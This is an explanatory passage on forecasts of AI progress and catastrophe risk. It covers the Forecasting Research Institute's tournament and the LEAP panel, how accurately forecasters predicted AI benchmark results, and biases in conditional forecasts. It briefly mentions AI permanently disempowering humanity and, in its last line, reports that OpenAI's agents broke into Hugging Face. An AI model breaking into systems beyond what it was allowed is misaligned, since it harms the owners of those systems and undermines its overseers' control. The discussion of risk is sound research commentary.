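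The agreement between LEAP and the economic study is weaker confirmation because the Forecasting Research Institute was involved in both and used nearly the same scenarios. A flaw in the scenarios would affect both sets of results. The same result from another team, using its own descriptions of slow and rapid progress, would be more convincing.

### Different questions and different people

Much of the variation in published risk figures arises because researchers asked about different events. The tournament shows this most clearly because the same groups answered several questions. The median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe of any kind would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 6% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%.

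AI Impacts' 2023 median and LEAP's figure for an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 are both 5%, but they measure different things because AI Impacts' question also covers permanent disempowerment. Someone could consistently give 1% to extinction from AI, 3% to AI killing a tenth of humanity and 10% to AI permanently taking control from people.

Forecasts also vary with the definition of AGI. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the tournament's superforecasters saw a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. That survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or AI that transformed the world as profoundly. More people answered the follow-up, which may account for some of the drop.

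The follow-up survey also included two questions about explosive growth. One was about the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous record. The other was about the chance of such a year by 2100 and did not mention AI. The median answers among 23 AI experts were 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so some of these experts must have contradicted themselves. Perhaps they thought of more reasons for rapid growth when the question mentioned "transformative AI".

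Other differences come from who was surveyed. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the self-selected Harvard audience's median estimate was about 50%, ten times the AI researchers' median.

Some disagreement remains even when people answer the same question and hear the same arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the tournament hardly changed either side's views. The specialists stayed more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run. Participants had an incentive to share their best arguments, so poor communication probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

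The paper suggests that people looked for evidence that supported their existing views, and did so more freely when nobody would soon prove them wrong. This fits two findings about the participants most worried about AI: they gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. But their forecasts could also be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it reaches AGI, decades from now, should give a low risk for the next few years and a high one for the century.

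The two sides did agree that AGI would raise the risk of human extinction. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of the risk that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 when they assumed that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. Their original estimates were so low that the higher ones were still far below those of many of the worried experts.

### The forecasters' record on AI

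By 2025, researchers knew the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual results of four tests of AI.

| AI's result on | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
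| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| The International Mathematical Olympiad (gold-medal standard in July 2025) | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The four results were not independent, because better language models raised all the scores. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. With the strongest possible link between them, that chance could be as high as 2.3%, or about 1 in 43, which is the chance the superforecasters gave the least likely result. The table could therefore reflect one big mistake about language models instead of four separate ones.

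The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but not overall. Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was small enough to be due to chance. On green technology, the experts made larger errors. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The energy and AI experts were different people, but both groups expected more progress than superforecasters did. The AI experts may have been more accurate partly because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology.

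Individual forecasters also did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the existing trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but the medians did not clearly beat the trend rule.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. Machine-learning researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress at first. By the second year the researchers had improved, but the superforecasters still underestimated it.

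LEAP's panel has made the same kind of error. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The difference amounts to only a few problems, however, because the set had just 15, as a reader pointed out. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while the four best earlier models had solved three between them.

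The panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the test's three easier tiers by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected at least 90%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the fourth and hardest tier in September 2026. AI has therefore almost certainly passed the panel's 2030 forecast about four years early.

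Forecasters even underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that LEAP's median forecast for when AI would outperform superforecasters was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that AI had probably caught up by 2026. Superforecasters' forecast was the closest, so they are not always the slowest to expect progress.

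Epoch AI found that median forecasts of AI's 2025 test scores were about right on two tests, including FrontierMath, and fairly close on two more. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suggests that many forecasters did not assume the existing trend would continue, and that they overestimated how reluctant companies would be to publish high scores. Forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting five, so the accurate forecasts don't contradict LEAP's failures.

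### Why this record says little about 2100

The tournament's organisers found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 early questions and how worried they were about the risks humanity faces by 2100. The organisers had hoped that early accuracy would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it did not.

This is partly because scores on short-range questions hardly differ between one small probability and another. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and LEAP's median expert later put it at 0.3%, which is 30 times higher. If no catastrophe happens, the Brier penalty is 0.003², or 0.000009, for the higher forecast and practically zero for the lower one. A forecaster who says 71% instead of 70% about an ordinary event that then occurs improves their score by 0.0059, which is more than 600 times the difference between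 the two catastrophe scores.

The short-range questions also tested different knowledge from what the long-range ones require. Someone can predict next year's test scores by extending a line on a graph. To estimate the risk in 2100, they have to judge whether AI will acquire goals its operators did not intend, whether governments will respond in time and whether safety methods will work on systems nobody has built. A person could be very good at the first kind of forecast and have no special insight into the second.

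Very few studies have tested long-range forecasts. The blog Astral Codex Ten cites one encouraging study of forecasts made 25 years ahead, but most researchers cannot wait that long. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1%, and AI experts put it at 9%. The results will help to show whether people whose eight-year forecasts were accurate have different views about the century, but they won't test the forecasts for 2100.

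### Underestimating AI is different from underestimating its effects

Even if experts underestimated AI's abilities, they aren't necessarily underestimating its effect on society. An ability has no effect until people use it, and the effect also depends on how everyone else responds. If experts underestimate how fast AI will improve but overestimate how fast hospitals will adopt it, their forecasts for medicine could be too high, too low or about right.

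Forecasters have also overestimated progress in some cases. Parry and colleagues' forecasters greatly overestimated how many beginners would complete laboratory tasks with AI's help, although AI had matched expert virologists on a written test years earlier than most forecasters expected. In the tournament, superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Progress that requires physical work, money and new equipment can easily be slower than people expect.

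Mistakes about the speed of AI progress also affect conditional forecasts less. A forecaster who misjudges how likely a scenario is can still be right about what would happen in it, and would then need to correct only the overall forecast.

The size of this correction depends on the gap between scenarios. If forecasters should have moved 20 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress, the economists' overall growth forecast for 2050 would rise by about 0.3 points, because their median forecasts for those scenarios differ by 1.5 points (0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3). For LEAP's catastrophe question, the gap in 2050 is four points, so the overall risk would rise by about 0.8 points, from 2% to 2.8%. These are approximations because the published figures are medians. The results are consistent with Karger and colleagues' finding that economists disagree more about what AI would do than about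 how fast it will improve.

The conditional forecasts could still be too low because the scenarios specify AI's abilities only for 2030, leaving forecasters to imagine the next 20 or 70 years themselves. If they imagine too little progress, they will probably underestimate the effects in both scenarios. It is hard to say how this would change the gap.

### When a gap between scenarios is not an effect of AI

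LEAP's experts expect the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 to be four percentage points higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. Speeding up AI wouldn't necessarily add that much risk, because a world with rapid progress may differ from one with slow progress in other ways.

Astral Codex Ten uses an election to illustrate the problem. Suppose voters tend to elect Democrats when the economy is already doing badly. A good forecaster would then expect a worse economy after a Democratic victory than after a Republican one, even if the choice of party made no difference. The forecast would be correct, but it wouldn't be a reason to vote Republican.

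For AI, rivalry between countries could have the same role as the bad economy, because countries that fear one another are more likely to rush AI development. The table uses invented numbers for 100 equally likely futures, 40 of which have fierce rivalry. Each cell gives the number of futures and the chance of a catastrophe in them.

| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Little rivalry | 50 futures, 1% | 10 futures, 3% |
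| Fierce rivalry | 10 futures, 4% | 30 futures, 6% |
| Average risk | 1.5% | 5.25% |

In this example, rapid progress adds two percentage points of risk whether or not rivalry is fierce. A forecaster who believed all this would answer LEAP's question with 1.5% for slow progress and 5.25% for rapid progress, a gap of 3.75 points. The other 1.75 points come from fierce rivalry, which is much more common in the rapid futures. A chip shortage that slowed AI without easing the rivalry would lower the risk by only two points.

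Regulation could have a similar effect. If strict safety laws both slowed AI down and made it less dangerous, some of the lower risk in the slow world would be due to the laws. Wealth could make the benefits of rapid AI progress look larger than they are. A long economic boom would pay for more AI research and better hospitals, so people might live longer in the rapid world partly because it was already richer.

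The bias can also go the other way. A war that destroyed chip factories would slow AI progress while making a catastrophe more likely. If forecasters expect many slow-progress futures to involve events like this, the gap understates the danger of rapid progress. Nobody knows which of these possibilities LEAP's panelists had in mind, so the direction of the overall bias is unknown. The Forecasting Research Institute claims only that its scenarios help to "partially identify" the added risk.

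One solution is to ask for a forecast in every cell of a table like the one above. This soon becomes impractical for people, because ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. AI forecasters could answer that many questions, but when the institute tested some about a year ago, they did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its researchers are now studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Unlike in the real world, they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

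### Other biases and their likely direction

People who think AI is important are more likely to spend time on a survey about it. This probably raises forecasts of both benefits and harms. It probably also widens the gap between forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress, since people who think AI matters little would expect its speed to make little difference. The effect is probably smaller in LEAP, whose main results held after reweighting, than in the Delphi study, whose specialists rated their own subjects. The shortage of respondents from leading AI companies may instead make forecasts of AI progress too low.

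The numbers and descriptions that researchers show respondents can raise or lower their answers. When LEAP asked what share of US work hours AI would assist in 2030, it told panelists that the recent figure was 2%, but a later version of the same research put it at about 4.1%. The median expert predicted 18%, nine times the figure they were shown. If panelists were thinking in multiples, the revised figure might have led them to predict about 37%. If they were picturing how people would work in 2030, it would have made little difference.

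Past figures probably make the rapid scenario look too much like the present, which would shrink the gap between forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios. LEAP's "slow" scenario also shrinks the gap because it is itself ambitious. But seeing the scenarios side by side may widen it, because respondents can easily feel that very different descriptions call for different answers. AI forecasters have a similar problem. Researchers at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that an AI asked to adopt the view that AGI is near raises all its AI-related forecasts without working out what would follow. Some human panelists may do the same. The net effect on the gap is unclear.

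Very small probabilities are easier to overstate than to understate, because nobody can answer less than zero. If 95 people answer 0.1% and five misunderstand the question and answer 50%, the mean is 2.6%. Medians avoid this problem, but they are still too high if most people write "1%" when they mean "almost impossible".

Such rounding up would also distort comparisons between scenarios. If everyone's answers were one percentage point too high, a true rise from 1% to 5% would appear as a rise from 2% to 6%. The difference would still be four points, but the risk would seem to have tripled when it had grown fivefold. LEAP's ratios could therefore be too low as well as too high.

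Finally, many of the answers were already old when they were published. The tournament's forecasters stopped updating a month before ChatGPT came out, and the newest AI Impacts and University College London answers both date from 2024. Old answers probably give dates for AGI that are too late, because respondents in AI Impacts' later surveys have expected HLMI sooner. It is less clear whether old answers overstate or understate the risk of harm. AI researchers have grown slightly more worried about extinction or disempowerment, but forecasts of an epidemic did not rise as expected once AI had matched the virologists.

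LEAP publishes much faster, but its forecasts can still predate important events. Its survey on the dangers of AI closed on 10 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.
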